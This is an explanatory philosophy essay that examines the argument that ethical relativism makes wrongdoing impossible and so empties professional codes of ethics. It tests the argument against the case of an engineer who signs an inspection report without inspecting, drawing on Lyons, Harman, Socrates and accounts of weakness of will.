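# Does ethical relativism make wrongdoing impossible, and with it professional codes of ethics?

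## What is the argument, and what is it aimed at?

Ethical relativism is the view that moral judgments are true or justified only relative to the standard of some person or group, and that no such standard is uniquely correct. A standard, in this sense, is the set of moral principles that a person or group accepts and judges by; "moral viewpoint" means the same thing. The view belongs to metaethics, the study of what moral judgments mean, whether they can be true, and what would make them true. Critics of relativism, teachers of professional ethics among them, often reply with some form of this argument:

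1. Any moral viewpoint is as valid as any other (the equal-validity premise).
2. People act only on what they find justified (the motivation premise).
3. Therefore no act that anyone actually does is wrong (the no-wrongdoing conclusion).

The argument then extends to professional codes of ethics. If nobody ever does wrong, no conduct is unethical, so a code that forbids unethical conduct forbids nothing.

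Suppose an engineer signs an inspection report on a structure without inspecting it, convinced that the structure is safe and that his signature will do no harm. By the motivation premise, he signed because his own standard justified it. A colleague who objects is judging by her own standard, which is no more valid than his by the equal-validity premise. Her objection therefore cannot show that he did wrong, and neither can anyone else's. The same reasoning applies to any person and any act, so the conclusion covers everything that anyone does.

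The numbered lines leave out one step, that an act is not wrong if it accords with a viewpoint as valid as any other. They also leave "valid" unexplained, and it cannot mean what logicians mean when they call an argument valid. Richard Lee, in *Two Types of Relativism*, a handout for philosophy students, finds the meaning unclear and suggests something like "rationally binding on" the people concerned. On that reading, the engineer is bound by his own standard but not by his colleague's, which binds only her.

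Hardly anyone who puts the argument forward believes its conclusion. Critics use it as a reductio ad absurdum, which refutes a claim by deriving something people cannot accept from it. *Moral Subjectivism* (2011), a University at Buffalo lecture guide, reports that the philosopher James Rachels used this strategy against the view that society decides what is right, and has students work out how it would apply to the view that each person's feelings decide. The critics give up the equal-validity premise to keep the ordinary belief that people sometimes do wrong. Someone who accepts the reasoning but rejects the conclusion has to drop at least one premise, but could drop the motivation premise instead.

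### What a professional code does

A professional code is a written statement by an organised profession of how its members must or should act, often backed by discipline. Sampford and Breakey, in *Ethics Codes*, describe such codes as official, public documents. The *Code of Ethics for Engineers* of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), an American body, requires engineers to be "objective and truthful in professional reports". The 2025 revision of the American Nurses Association's *Code of Ethics for Nurses* calls itself a "nonnegotiable moral standard of nursing practice". The engineer who signed without looking has broken the NSPE rule on truthful reports. He has also broken the same code's rule against material misrepresentation of fact, because anyone who reads the report will assume that an inspection took place.

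Professional codes exist in large part because outsiders cannot check professional work for themselves. *Ethics & Professional Responsibility*, an engineering textbook from Cleveland State University, gives the example of a bridge. A person without training in structural engineering cannot tell whether it is safe to cross, and has to trust the engineers who designed it and those who check it. A teaching module on professional ethics from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) makes the same point about clients in general, who trust a professional because he or she belongs to a group that keeps to certain standards.

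The philosopher Judith Lichtenberg (1996), in *What Are Codes of Ethics For?*, argues that a written code can make a difference because most people are neither good enough to behave well without one nor bad enough to ignore it. They stray when the temptation is strong, when compliance requires a large sacrifice, or when the harm to others looks slight. The engineer who expects no harm from his signature is much like the people she describes.

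Lichtenberg describes several ways in which a code can work on people like this. It can make a person put into words what he is doing. Her example is a professor who regularly makes passes at his students and has never thought of this as a breach of his responsibilities. An explicit rule makes it harder for him to keep overlooking this, but its wording has to be specific. The American Medical Association at one time condemned "sexual misconduct" without saying what counted, so each doctor could assume that his own behaviour did not. A later version counts any sexual contact during the physician-patient relationship. A code can also record the experience of many practitioners with hard cases, and it can solve coordination problems. One practitioner who gives up a profitable kind of advertising may lose business to the others, but nobody is at a disadvantage if the whole profession gives it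 up. Finally, a profession that publishes its duties commits itself in public, and its members can no longer plead ignorance. Mark Frankel makes the related point that a code clarifies, for outsiders as well as members, the norms that ought to govern professional behaviour.

Codes are also used to discipline members of a profession. UNODC distinguishes aspirational codes, which set goals, from disciplinary codes, which carry sanctions, and notes that many codes mix the two. The nurses' association describes its provisions on a healthier society and a healthier world as aspirational but treats the code as a whole as binding. Sanctions range from a private reprimand to the loss of professional status, and they do not always come from the body that wrote the code. Lichtenberg notes that the American Medical Association can at most expel a doctor, who may go on practising. But a state licensing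 board may treat the code as evidence of the standard of practice when deciding whether to revoke the doctor's licence. Codes bind American lawyers more directly, because each state's supreme court adopts one as a legally binding rule, and a lawyer who breaks it can be disbarred. In *Thinking Like an Engineer*, an essay first published in 1991, Davis (2009) holds that a code of ethics is central both to advising engineers and to judging their conduct.

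The further step of the argument can be read in two ways. On the first reading, it concerns the word "ethically" in the engineers' general duty to act "honorably, responsibly, ethically, and lawfully". If no act were wrong, that word would exclude nothing. But most of the engineers' rules name particular acts, and a person who thinks that no act is wrong can still tell a true report from a false one. On the second reading, the step is that the acts these rules name would not be wrong. A disciplinary board could establish that an engineer broke a written rule, but it could not truthfully add that he had done anything unethical.

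### Three claims under one name

People use "relativism" for at least three claims, and the argument bears on only one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004, revised June 2026) distinguishes empirical, metaethical and normative positions.

Descriptive relativism is the empirical claim that moral views differ deeply and widely from one society to another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* illustrates this with a story from Herodotus. The Persian king Darius asked some Greeks how much money it would take for them to eat their dead fathers, as a people called the Callatiae did, and they said no amount would be enough. He then asked some Callatiae whether they would burn their fathers' bodies, as the Greeks did, and they were horrified. Researchers dispute how far such differences go. Some apparent moral disagreements come from different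 beliefs about the facts, such as whether a god will punish an act.

"Ethical relativism" here means metaethical relativism, which is a claim about truth or justification. On this view, the judgment that polygamy is morally wrong may be true relative to one society and false relative to another, but it is not true or false absolutely.

Normative relativism is the view that we should tolerate people whose moral views differ from ours, and in particular should not interfere with them when no rational argument can settle the disagreement.

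A descriptive relativist observes that some engineers see nothing wrong with signing an inspection report for a structure they feel sure of, while others are appalled. A metaethical relativist holds that signing is wrong by some standards and not by others, and that there is no further question of whether it is wrong. A normative relativist says the appalled engineers should leave the signer alone. A person can accept any one of these claims without the others. For example, many people believe that engineers disagree about such signatures and that some of those engineers are mistaken.

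In public debate, people tend to make the claims together. In 1947 the American Anthropological Association, in a statement to the United Nations on human rights, declared that "standards and values are relative to the culture from which they derive". Anthropologists had long documented how much cultures differ. In the statement, the association added a claim about the status of values and used it to object to a declaration of rights for all mankind.

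The argument is aimed at a strong form of the metaethical claim. A person can deny that any standard is uniquely correct without holding that all standards are equally valid. David Wong, one of the best-known contemporary relativists, holds that human nature and the human condition limit how far moral systems can diverge and still count as true moralities. A relativist like Wong would not accept the equal-validity premise as it stands.

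Relativists also differ about whose standard counts. Individual relativism, which many textbooks call subjectivism, uses a single person's standard, while group relativism uses that of a society, profession or other group. Relativists make a separate choice between the standard of the person who acts (agent relativism) and that of the person who judges (appraiser relativism). The equal-validity premise fits individual relativism most directly, because it covers any viewpoint, even one held by only one engineer.

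The main rival to all these views is moral realism, which holds that some moral judgments are true regardless of what anyone thinks or feels about them. A realist will say that if the engineer was wrong to sign, he would have been wrong even if he, his firm and every other engineer had approved.

### McFarland's version for engineers

Michael McFarland, a Jesuit and computer scientist, gave engineers a version of the argument in *Occidental Engineering Case Study* (2012). He starts with conduct that many people would rather not judge, such as taking drugs, viewing pornography or collecting automatic weapons. He grants that a pluralistic society needs some tolerance of this sort. He then supposes that the drug user robs a convenience store and kills the owner, the pornography viewer abuses young children, and the weapons collector takes a neighbouring family hostage and kills three police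 officers who try to rescue them.

McFarland writes that even very tolerant people will want to say that these acts are wrong and that someone must prevent them. He argues that a true relativist is not entitled to say so. Under relativism, if a child abuser believes that children were meant for abuse, nobody has grounds to criticise that belief. If a zealot is convinced that God has commanded him to make war on a society of unbelievers, there are no common principles from which to question him. The relativist also cannot object to people who force their own morality on others, whether their victims are gay people, smokers or bicycle riders. McFarland says the result would be "complete chaos" if a society took relativism seriously.

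McFarland suspects that most people who say we should not criticise others mean something milder, which he calls the principle of noninterference: any act is acceptable if it harms no one except the person who does it. But that is a moral principle, and those who hold it expect everybody to observe it, so they must argue for it over other principles, just as any other moralist must. The engineer who signs without reading might reason this way, since he is sure that his signature will hurt nobody.

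McFarland never states the motivation premise. His examples don't need it, because the abuser and the zealot both act from conviction, and their conviction is supposed to rule out criticism. His conclusion therefore covers only people who believe in what they do. The numbered version of the argument extends it to everyone else by assuming that everyone acts from conviction of this kind. McFarland then raises similar objections to group relativism and ends with a short list of duties, from the philosopher W. D. Ross, that he thinks people of good will in many cultures share.

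### Where else the argument appears

The argument has no single author. McFarland's text also appears on the website of the Online Ethics Center's *Foundations of Ethical Judgement*, and other teachers have their own versions. The textbook writer Louis Pojman is a frequent source. Lee, in *Pojman's Arguments Against Conventionalism*, quotes him as saying that subjectivism leads to "the demise of morality altogether", and Goforth, in *You Have Your Truth, I have Mine*, reports his remark that subjectivism would make Hitler as moral as Gandhi so long as each lived by his own standards. IEET's *Is Ethics Relative?*, an introductory essay, uses the example of a person who enjoys torturing small children. That person need not think the torture justified, so this version does not use the motivation premise. The University of Minnesota Duluth's *Ethical Systems*, a set of lecture notes for computing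 students, objects instead that if right and wrong are relative to the individual, people cannot discuss morality rationally with one another.

In American Nurse's *Ethics, relatively speaking*, an instructor wrote to the American Nurses Association about a student who had said in an assignment that ethics "may be different for everyone". Nelda Godfrey, answering for the association's ethics centre, called relativism a recognised ethical perspective and said that the student could hold it personally. But she added that, as a professional nurse, the student would also want guidance from the code on what nurses ought to do, and would have to give compassionate, respectful and competent care even where it conflicted with her own beliefs.

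## Whose standard decides whether an act is wrong?

The nursing student's remark that ethics "may be different for everyone" leaves open whose ethics applies when one person judges another's act. A nurse may withhold a painkiller with a clear conscience while the patient thinks this is cruel. If right and wrong depend on a standard, then whether the nurse acted wrongly depends on whether that standard is the nurse's or the patient's.

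The philosopher David Lyons separated the two possibilities in a 1976 article. *My Notes on Lyons, “Ethical Relativism and the Problem of Incoherence”*, an ethics course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, gives his definitions. Under agent's-group relativism, an act is right exactly when it fits the norms of the agent's group. Under appraiser's-group relativism, a moral judgment is valid exactly when it fits the norms of the judging person's group. Sturgeon (1994) notes in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Relativism* that Lyons quickly extended the distinction to the norms of individuals. This gives four kinds of relativism, since the deciding standard can be the agent's or the appraiser's, and either personal or shared.

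The choice of standard can change whether a moral judgment is true. In *The Problem for Normative Cultural Relativism*, Tilley (1998) imagines that Ruth does something that the norms of her culture allow but the norms of Chen's culture do not. Chen's statement that she did wrong is true under appraiser relativism, which applies the norms of his culture, but false under agent relativism, which applies the norms of hers.

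### The argument in symbols

Let x be any act and a the person who does it. Write F(a, x) for "a's standard forbids x", D(x) for "someone actually does x", and W(x) for "x is wrong". The argument then runs:

1. W(x) → F(a, x). An act is wrong only if the standard of the person who does it forbids it.
2. D(x) → not F(a, x). Nobody does what his or her own standard forbids.
3. Therefore D(x) → not W(x). No act that anyone does is wrong.

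The step is logically valid, meaning that if lines 1 and 2 are true, line 3 must be. By line 1, an act is wrong only if the standard of the person who did it forbids it. By line 2, that standard does not forbid anything the person has done. It follows that no act anyone has done is wrong. The proof does not depend on the kind of act, so it applies to murder as well as to writing an inspection report.

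Line 1 is one half of individual agent relativism. The proof doesn't use the other half, that an act is wrong whenever the agent's standard forbids it. Line 2 is the motivation premise, reduced to what the proof needs, and we can grant it for the moment. The conclusion follows because both lines concern the same standard, the agent's own.

Now suppose that the group's standard decides. Line 1 becomes W(x) ↔ F(g, x), where g is the agent's group, while line 2 still concerns only the agent's personal standard. The conclusion can then fail. The engineer who signed without inspecting satisfies line 2, because his own standard allowed the signature, but he did wrong because his profession's standard forbids it. This requires only that a group can have a standard that some of its members do not share. Kagan's *Answering Moral Skepticism* compares the rules of Spanish grammar in Mexico, which hold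 because speakers largely agree on them, even though not every speaker accepts every rule. A critic could repair the proof by changing line 2 to "nobody does what his or her group's standard forbids", but disciplinary cases show that this is false.

Appraiser relativism replaces the plain W(x) with the judgment "x is wrong" as made by some person j, which is true if and only if F(j, x). Line 2 limits what agents do but not what other people's standards forbid, so the colleague who says that the engineer did wrong can be right. The no-wrongdoing conclusion becomes a moral judgment too, true or false by the standard of whoever makes it. It would be true when the engineer makes it only if his standard condemned nothing that anybody has ever done. Hardly anyone has a standard like that. McFarland's zealot doesn't, since he makes war on a whole society for its unbelief.

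Under individual agent relativism, there can also be a gap between what a person thinks his standard permits and what it actually implies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether "true relative to a society's code" depends on what people think the code requires or on what its fundamental standards actually imply, and the same question arises for an individual's code. Suppose the engineer's own principle is never to vouch for anything he has not checked, and he persuades himself that a glance at the drawings counts as checking. He thinks his signature is justified, but his own principle forbids it, so line 2 no longer follows from the motivation premise.

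To show that relativism makes wrongdoing impossible, a critic has to equate a person's standard with whatever that person concludes at the time. The philosopher Richard Brandt described such a view, on which if someone thinks it is right to do something, then it is right for him to do it. Harman (1978) quotes this formula in *What is Moral Relativism?* and finds it not very plausible.

### One signature, four judges

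The engineer's client, a property developer, wanted the paperwork quickly. He sees no harm in signing unseen, and neither do the other developers he deals with. A member of the profession's disciplinary board accepts the engineers' code and condemns the signature. A critic who lives next to the structure also condemns it, and her neighbours agree with her. The table shows whether the sentence "The engineer did wrong to sign" is true when each of these three people, or the engineer himself, says it.

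| Kind of relativism | Deciding standard | Engineer | Client | Board member | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual agent | The engineer's own | False | False | False | False |
| Group agent | The engineering profession's | True | True | True | True |
| Individual appraiser | The speaker's own | False | False | True | True |
| Group appraiser | That of the speaker's group | True | False | True | True |

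Individual agent relativism is the only version that clears the engineer no matter who is judging him. But it also makes the board member and the critic mistaken, so it conflicts with the tolerant idea that everyone has a point. Under group agent relativism, the engineer is mistaken, however sincere he is. Oddly, under group appraiser relativism the client can truthfully say that the engineer did nothing wrong, but the engineer cannot, because he has to judge by his profession's standard.

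The group agent row assumes that the engineer's group is his profession. If it is his firm, and everyone there signs reports unseen, every entry in that row changes to "false". Kagan asks whether a relativist should say that someone who is an American, a Hindu and a member of the Mob must follow the code of the largest group, the smallest, or the one he most identifies with, and finds no obvious answer. Lyons saw that such cases could bring conflicting valid judgments into agent's-group relativism too. Kagan also asks whether a code binds the members of a society or everyone within its borders, which matters in practice when an engineer from one country inspects a bridge in another.

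Professional relativism holds that a professional's conduct is right or wrong only by the profession's own standard. This avoids the difficulty of deciding which group's standard applies by fixing the group in advance. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia observes, which group counts is itself a morally significant question, and there seems to be no objective way to divide people into the relevant groups.

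### Lyons's problem of incoherence

Lyons used his distinction to show where relativism runs into a logical problem. Claudia has an abortion. Alice judges that it was wrong, and Barbara judges that it was not. If Alice's and Barbara's groups have different norms, appraiser's-group relativism can make both judgments valid, although they appear to contradict each other. Agent's-group relativism avoids this problem, at least while Claudia belongs to only one group, because only that group's norms apply to her act. Tilley raises the same difficulty with a single speaker. Juan tells Yoko that her claim that abortion is morally right is perfectly true, then adds that abortion is not morally right. He seems plainly to contradict himself, but appraiser relativism implies that his whole remark could be true.

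A relativist can remove the contradiction by reinterpreting the sentences. Perhaps Alice means only that the abortion violates her group's norms, and Barbara that it does not violate the norms of hers. Both statements can be true, but then the women are not disagreeing, though they think they are. The reinterpretation also causes a problem for agreement. *A ‘Parallel Arguments’ Response to Harman’s Case for Appraiser Relativism* uses an example from the philosopher Robert Streiffer. Smith says that stealing money is immoral, and Jones replies, "That's true: stealing money is immoral." Speakers of English take Jones to be making one point. On the relativist's reading, he makes two points, that stealing breaks Smith's standard and that it breaks his own.

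Lyons thinks the disagreement between Alice and Barbara cannot lie in their attitudes, one disapproving and the other not. He holds that a moral attitude rests on a moral belief, and if each woman believes only something about her own group's norms, their beliefs do not conflict, so neither do their attitudes. This is open to doubt, since people's preferences often clash without any conflict of belief.

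*Is Moral Relativism Consistent?* (1985) offers relativists another defence. If one code contains a norm and another contains its negation, the relativist can call both codes correct in the strongest sense of "correct" that applies to moral norms, because he denies that norms can be correct apart from a code. Truth relativists such as Max Kölbel and John MacFarlane instead hold that Alice and Barbara can dispute a single claim whose truth varies with the assessor's perspective.

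None of this supports the argument that relativism makes wrongdoing impossible. If Lyons's charge is correct, it is a reason to reject appraiser relativism, but a different one from the critics', because under appraiser relativism many people do wrong.

### Where line 1 comes from

The critics' argument starts from the equal-validity premise, but its conclusion requires line 1, the claim that an act is wrong only if the agent's own standard forbids it. Harman, himself a relativist, drew distinctions that show how much the two claims differ.

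Harman's normative moral relativism, a claim about agents, holds that two people can be subject to different moral demands without any more basic demand on both that, given their different situations, explains the difference. It is unrelated to the principle of toleration with a similar name. Jack's duty to drive on the left in England and Mary's duty to drive on the right in France are not an example, because one rule, to drive on the side that law and custom designate, covers them both. Moral judgment relativism, a claim about meaning, holds that moral judgments refer implicitly to some person, group or set of demands, much as "tall" refers to a comparison class, so that George may be tall for a man but not for a basketball player. Meta-ethical relativism, in Harman's narrow sense, holds that two people can make conflicting judgments about the same case and both be fully right, even when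 the case is not borderline.

Harman argues that a person can accept any one of these without the others. His example is an existentialist who thinks that each person is subject only to the principles he or she accepts. This view is a form of normative moral relativism and is very nearly line 1. Yet the existentialist can deny that conflicting judgments about one agent are both correct, because the agent's own principles will support at most one of them. The equal-validity premise seems to be a form of meta-ethical relativism, and accepting it does not by itself commit someone to line 1.

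The usual grounds for the two positions also differ. According to *A ‘Parallel Arguments’ Response to Harman’s Case for Appraiser Relativism*, appraiser relativists typically start from moral disagreements that persist among reasonable people. Agent relativists start from the thought that nobody can have a duty to do what he could never be brought to care about. Neither consideration supports the other position. Even if the engineer and his colleague could never settle their dispute, it would not follow that his standard, rather than hers, decides whether he did wrong.

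Harman holds something close to line 1, but with a proviso. In his view, a moral demand applies to a person only if that person accepts it, or fails to accept it only because of ignorance of the non-moral facts, a failure to think something through, or a defect such as irrationality. The duty to inspect could therefore apply to an engineer who would have accepted it had he thought about what readers of his report would assume, and he could then violate it. Harman is inclined to think that the demand not to kill does not apply to some professional criminals, who have no qualms about killing for gain and are neither ignorant nor confused. But he does not conclude that nobody ever does wrong.

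Line 1 also looks more like a moral rule than a theory about moral rules. Sepielli, in *How Relativism Got Meta*, sets relativism beside utilitarianism as a theory of what makes acts right or wrong. Relativism makes this depend on people's opinions, as utilitarianism makes it depend on well-being. Harman considers the objection that his existentialist makes one demand of everybody, to act on the principles they accept. He answers that the demand common to everyone is to be rational, which is not a moral demand. Boghossian, in *Three Kinds of Relativism*, calls positions that build relativism on a small set of absolute principles "absolutist relativism". If line 1 is such a principle, it holds for everyone, including people whose viewpoint rejects it. That is hard to reconcile with the premise that all viewpoints are equally valid.

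### What "as valid as" has to mean

Brandt defined ethical relativism in 1959 as the thesis that "there are conflicting ethical opinions that are equally valid". Sturgeon points out that "valid" here clearly refers to a kind of justifiability, not truth. If the word has the same meaning in the critics' premise, the premise is that conflicting moral views can be equally well supported.

That is too weak to support the argument. Two people with different evidence can both be justified in what they say about the chance of rain, though at most one of them is right, and Lyons thinks the same could be true of moral judgments. Wright (2021), in *Alethic pluralism, deflationism and faultless disagreement*, argues more generally that someone can reason without fault and still, through bad luck, reach a false opinion. So even if the engineer's view of his signature is as well supported as his colleague's,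 he may have done wrong without anyone being able to prove it. That would give a disciplinary board reason to be cautious but no reason to call him innocent.

The philosopher R. M. Hare argued that a moral judgment can be justified by principles a person has adopted after considering their consequences, but cannot be objectively correct or incorrect. Justification would then be the only validity that moral judgments have. Lyons replied that we understand "justified" partly by contrast with "correct", so it is unclear what "justified" means without that contrast.

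Many people who say that all moral views are equally valid probably mean that everyone is equally entitled to hold their own. The nurses' association granted the student this when it said that she could be a relativist in private, but in the same reply it told her what care she owed her patients. Likewise, the engineer is free to think that inspections are a waste of time, but that doesn't entitle him to sign for one he never made.

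Suppose, then, that the premise means "equally true". On Harman's account, the judgment that abortion is wrong is true only if abortion is wrong, and the judgment that it is not wrong is true only if it is not wrong, so anyone who calls both judgments true seems to accept a contradiction. If the colleague's judgment that the engineer did wrong is as true as his own judgment, then it is true that he did wrong. The premise therefore supports the conclusion that every act anyone condemns is wrong as much as it supports the conclusion that no act is wrong.

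The argument needs "valid" to mean "true", because an agent can have a well-supported viewpoint, or a right to it, and still act wrongly. It also needs the agent's standard alone to settle what is true for every judge. The colleague's judgment of the engineer is then false, and her viewpoint about his acts is less valid than his. Lee suggests that "valid" means something like "rationally binding on" a person, which comes closest to saving the premise. Each standard would then bind only its holder, as each country's law governs its own territory.

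Moral views are not usually limited in this way. Kagan observes that a principle such as "lying is forbidden" appears to apply to everyone, whatever their society. The colleague thinks that no engineer may sign for an inspection that did not happen. A relativist must either call her belief false or interpret it as implicitly restricted to her.

Relativists don't have to hold that all moral systems are equally valid. Sodoma (2021), in *Moral Relativism, Metalinguistic Negotiation, and the Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, defines moral relativism by four claims: what morality requires depends on a system of moral norms; there is, or could be, more than one such system; the systems give conflicting verdicts; and they are in some sense on a par. She calls it highly controversial to read "on a par" as "equally valid", and notes that the claim of equal validity sometimes comes from relativism's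 opponents rather than its defenders. That claim also seems to presuppose the absolute standard that relativists deny, since comparing the systems requires some standard. She proposes instead that systems of moral norms have a function, which they can perform better or worse. Two systems would be equally valid only if they performed it equally well.

### Three ways to read "act ethically"

Any code that tells members of a profession to act ethically raises the same question of whose standard counts. A relativist cannot take "ethically" to mean "by the one correct standard", so the word must refer to some other standard.

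If the clause means that members must do nothing that any moral viewpoint condemns, it forbids nearly everything. Some people think it wrong to charge interest, give a blood transfusion or work on the Sabbath. The clause could also be impossible to follow. Some pacifists condemn all work on weapons, and some patriots condemn engineers who refuse it, so an engineer whose government asked her to design a missile would violate the clause whether she accepted or refused.

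If the clause means "by your own standard", it forbids almost nothing. It amounts to the existentialist's demand that people act on the principles they accept. If line 2 is true, everyone always does this, so the clause rules out nothing that anyone will actually do. If line 2 is false, an engineer who signs violates the clause only if signing goes against their conscience. Lichtenberg's professor, who had never thought of his passes at students as a breach of his responsibilities, would probably comply with it too.

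If the clause means "by the standard of this code", its application is definite. The engineer broke the rule on truthful reports, so he acted unethically. But the clause then adds nothing to the code's other rules, and "unethical" may mean no more than "against our rules". Harman notes that the law can oblige a person to do something he has no reason at all to do, whereas a person who morally ought to do something has a reason to do it. A profession can create obligations of the legal kind by writing them down. LibreTexts' *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, an online edition of a book by the philosopher David Velleman, discusses the general problem: local customs are easy to find, but they seem to lack the binding force of morality.

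The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a possible way round it. Outsiders can accept that an act is "wrong according to code X" without caring about the code, but a member who tells another that it is "wrong for us" is saying what both of them should do. This doesn't explain why the code has authority over "us". Harman's own theory appeals to implicit agreements among the people concerned. Another answer is that a group's standards have authority if its reasonable and well-informed members would accept them. The encyclopedia raises the question of why only members should then count, and not all reasonable and well-informed people. This objection is especially strong against professional codes, since most people who cross a bridge, for example, are not engineers.

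## Do people act only on what they find justified?

Under individual agent relativism, the conclusion that wrongdoing is impossible follows only if nobody ever does what their own standard forbids. Critics who use the argument seldom defend this premise, and anyone who has felt guilty while doing something has a reason to doubt it. But Socrates held something like it, and many philosophers today hold a weaker view that sounds similar.

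### Socrates on doing wrong willingly

In Plato's *Protagoras* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1924), Socrates describes the common opinion that a man may know what is best and still do something else, because passion, pleasure or fear rules him. On that opinion, he says, knowledge is like a slave that any other force can drag about. He rejects this view and tries to show that the usual explanation, that pleasure overcomes people, makes no sense.

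Socrates first gets his listeners to agree that things are good only because they end in pleasure or relief from pain, and bad only because they end in pain or the loss of pleasure. "Good" and "pleasant" are then two names for one thing. So the claim that a man knowingly does evil because pleasure overcomes him becomes the claim that he does evil because good overcomes him, which Socrates finds ridiculous. Being overcome can only mean accepting a greater evil in exchange for a lesser good. Socrates compares this mistake to an error of sight. Just as an object looks bigger close up than far away, a pleasure today looks bigger than the illness it will bring. The man has measured wrongly, so his fault is ignorance. Socrates concludes that "no one willingly goes after evil or what he thinks to be evil".

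The argument depends on treating pleasure as the only good. Protagoras at first objects that some pleasant things are not good. If he is right, a person can give up honesty for a pleasant afternoon without misjudging the size of either.

Plato's *Meno*, which the Perseus digital library publishes in English, contains a shorter argument. Meno thinks some people desire things they know to be evil. Socrates asks whether these people expect the evil to benefit them or to harm them. Those who expect a benefit don't know that the thing is evil, so they desire something they suppose to be good. Those who expect harm must also expect to be miserable, which nobody wants, so Meno concedes that nobody desires what they know to be evil.

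"Evil" in this exchange means bad for the person who gets it, and Socrates has not yet shown anything about acts that are bad for other people. In *The "Prudential Paradox"*, Brickhouse and Smith (2010) distinguish the prudential paradox, that nobody acts against his own belief about what is best for him, from the moral paradox, that nobody voluntarily does what is unjust. They hold that the moral paradox depends on the prudential one. In *Is the Prudential Paradox in the Meno?* (2011), they credit Gerasimos Santas with first separating the two claims clearly, in 1964. Until then, few scholars took Socrates' psychology seriously, because some people are plainly eager to do injustice when they can get away with it.

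To get from the prudential paradox to the moral one, Socrates needs the further claim that injustice harms the person who does it. He believed this, but an engineer who collects a fee for an inspection he never made, and is never found out, probably doesn't believe that the fraud harmed him.

Socrates also reached a different conclusion from the critics. He thought that people do wrong out of ignorance, which implies that wrongdoing exists and that there is a moral truth wrongdoers don't know. Individual relativists deny that there is any moral truth beyond each person's own standard. The critics' argument therefore combines a premise Socrates might have accepted with one he would have rejected.

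### The guise of the good

The modern descendant of the Socratic thesis, called the guise of the good, holds that whatever people do intentionally, they do because they see something good in it. Tenenbaum traces versions of it from Plato to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, two founders of the contemporary philosophy of action, in the handbook chapter *The Guise of the Good*.

The main argument that people act only on what they find justified concerns what makes an action intelligible. If a man says he is pumping water so that it can flow another mile south, we still want to know why he wants it there. If he says the children there have no clean water, we stop asking. Anscombe imagined someone who hunts out all the green books in his house, spreads them carefully on the roof, and says he did it for no particular reason. We can't understand him, apparently because we can't see what good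 he saw in it.

Raz (2008) argues in *On the Guise of the Good* that people who act intentionally know what they are doing, and that their beliefs about the act lead them to do it and guide them until they finish. He takes this to mean that they endorse the act in some respect, which they can do only if they think it has some value. He uses "value" very broadly. In one of his examples, a miner votes against closing a colliery purely on principle, with no hope of keeping it open. The miner may deny that his vote does any good, but he sees something in its favour.

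This thesis is easy to confuse with two others, and "people act only on what they find justified" could express any of the three:

- **The some-good claim:** people see something good in what they do.
- **The best-option claim:** people think that what they do is best, all things considered, among the options open to them.
- **The permissibility claim:** people think that what they do is morally permissible.

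Suppose an engineer signs for an inspection he hasn't made because he wants to be home for his daughter's birthday. He sees some good in signing, and he may or may not think it the best thing to do. Either way, he may know that it is wrong. Even if people always do what they think best, it doesn't follow that they always think what they do is permissible, unless they always treat moral reasons as decisive when they weigh their options. Someone who accepts a large bribe may think it well worth taking and never doubt that taking it is wrong.

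The critics need the permissibility claim, because only that claim rules out acts that the agent's own standard forbids. Raz defends only the some-good claim. He writes that the thesis holds "merely that agents see some good in what they do", and he designed it to allow for people who are convinced that they are choosing the greater evil.

### Weakness of will

*Weakness of the Will*, an encyclopedia entry, explains that the Greek word *akrasia* means a lack of power over oneself, and that Aristotle's akratic person gives in to temptations that most people master. Aristotle thought Socrates' denial of akrasia plainly conflicted with what we observe. In Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he contrasts the self-indulgent person, who pursues every pleasure because he thinks he should, with the akratic, who pursues the same pleasures while thinking he shouldn't. He concedes something to Socrates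 by comparing the akratic's knowledge at the moment of acting to that of a drunk man reciting verses. But if the motivation premise were true, there would be no akratics, only self-indulgent people.

Davidson gave the standard modern account of weakness of will in 1970. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008), he counted an act as weak-willed when the agent does it intentionally, believes he could do something else, and judges that the alternative would be better, all things considered. Davidson was certain that such acts occur, but he also accepted two principles that seem to rule them out. The first is that people who judge one act better than another want to do it more. The second is that people who want to do one act more than another, and believe themselves free to do either, will do the one they want more if they intentionally do either.

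His solution was to distinguish judging an act better "all things considered" from judging it better outright. The first judgment is relative to a body of reasons, as when a detective says that the evidence so far points to Colonel Mustard but hasn't yet concluded that Mustard is guilty. Likewise, a weak-willed person sees that his reasons favour studying but never concludes outright that studying is better, so he can watch television without violating either principle. He is irrational, because a rational person acts on the balance of all the available reasons, but he doesn't contradict himself.

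Many philosophers think Davidson's account covers too few cases. Michael Bratman's example is Sam, who is depressed and deep into a bottle of wine although he has to be up early. When a friend asks how he can think it best to drink, Sam answers that he doesn't: "I think it would be best to abstain. Still, I'm drinking." Sam seems to have reached a conclusion about what is best. Tenenbaum, who defends the guise of the good, replies that Sam can believe abstaining is best and yet, in drinking, treat drinking as good. This is irrational, like keeping a belief after the evidence for it has been discredited.

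If Tenenbaum is right, the some-good claim still holds, and if Davidson is right, so does a thin version of the best-option claim. Neither account helps the critics. If an engineer thinks that everything he knows, including his duty to the people who will use the structure, counts against signing, he has a standard that forbids signing, even if he then treats signing as good in some way.

People also act against their moral judgment for reasons other than selfish temptation. Jonathan Bennett pointed to Huckleberry Finn, who believes he ought to hand over his friend Jim, an escaped slave, because Jim is Miss Watson's property, but can't bring himself to do it. Most readers think Huck does the right thing, but his own moral judgment condemns it.

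### Hare's argument that nobody acts against a sincere "ought"

R. M. Hare, whose view of justification Lyons disputed, comes closest to giving the critics the premise they need. He reasoned that moral judgments exist to guide conduct, so "I ought to do this" must settle the question "What shall I do?" He thought that only a command to oneself, "Let me do this", can settle it, and that anyone who sincerely accepts such a command obeys it when the time comes, if he can. Hare concluded that, by the meaning of the words, "everyone always does what he thinks he ought to" when he is able to.

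Hare dealt with apparent exceptions in two ways. He held that some people, like Medea overpowered by her passions, cannot help themselves. Others, he said, use "ought" as if in inverted commas, meaning only that most people would say they ought. Both kinds of people exist, but J. L. Austin described someone who is neither. He wrote that "we often succumb to temptation with calm and even with finesse." In his example, ice cream at a college dinner is divided into one segment for each person at the table, and he takes two without losing control of himself or snatching at the dish.

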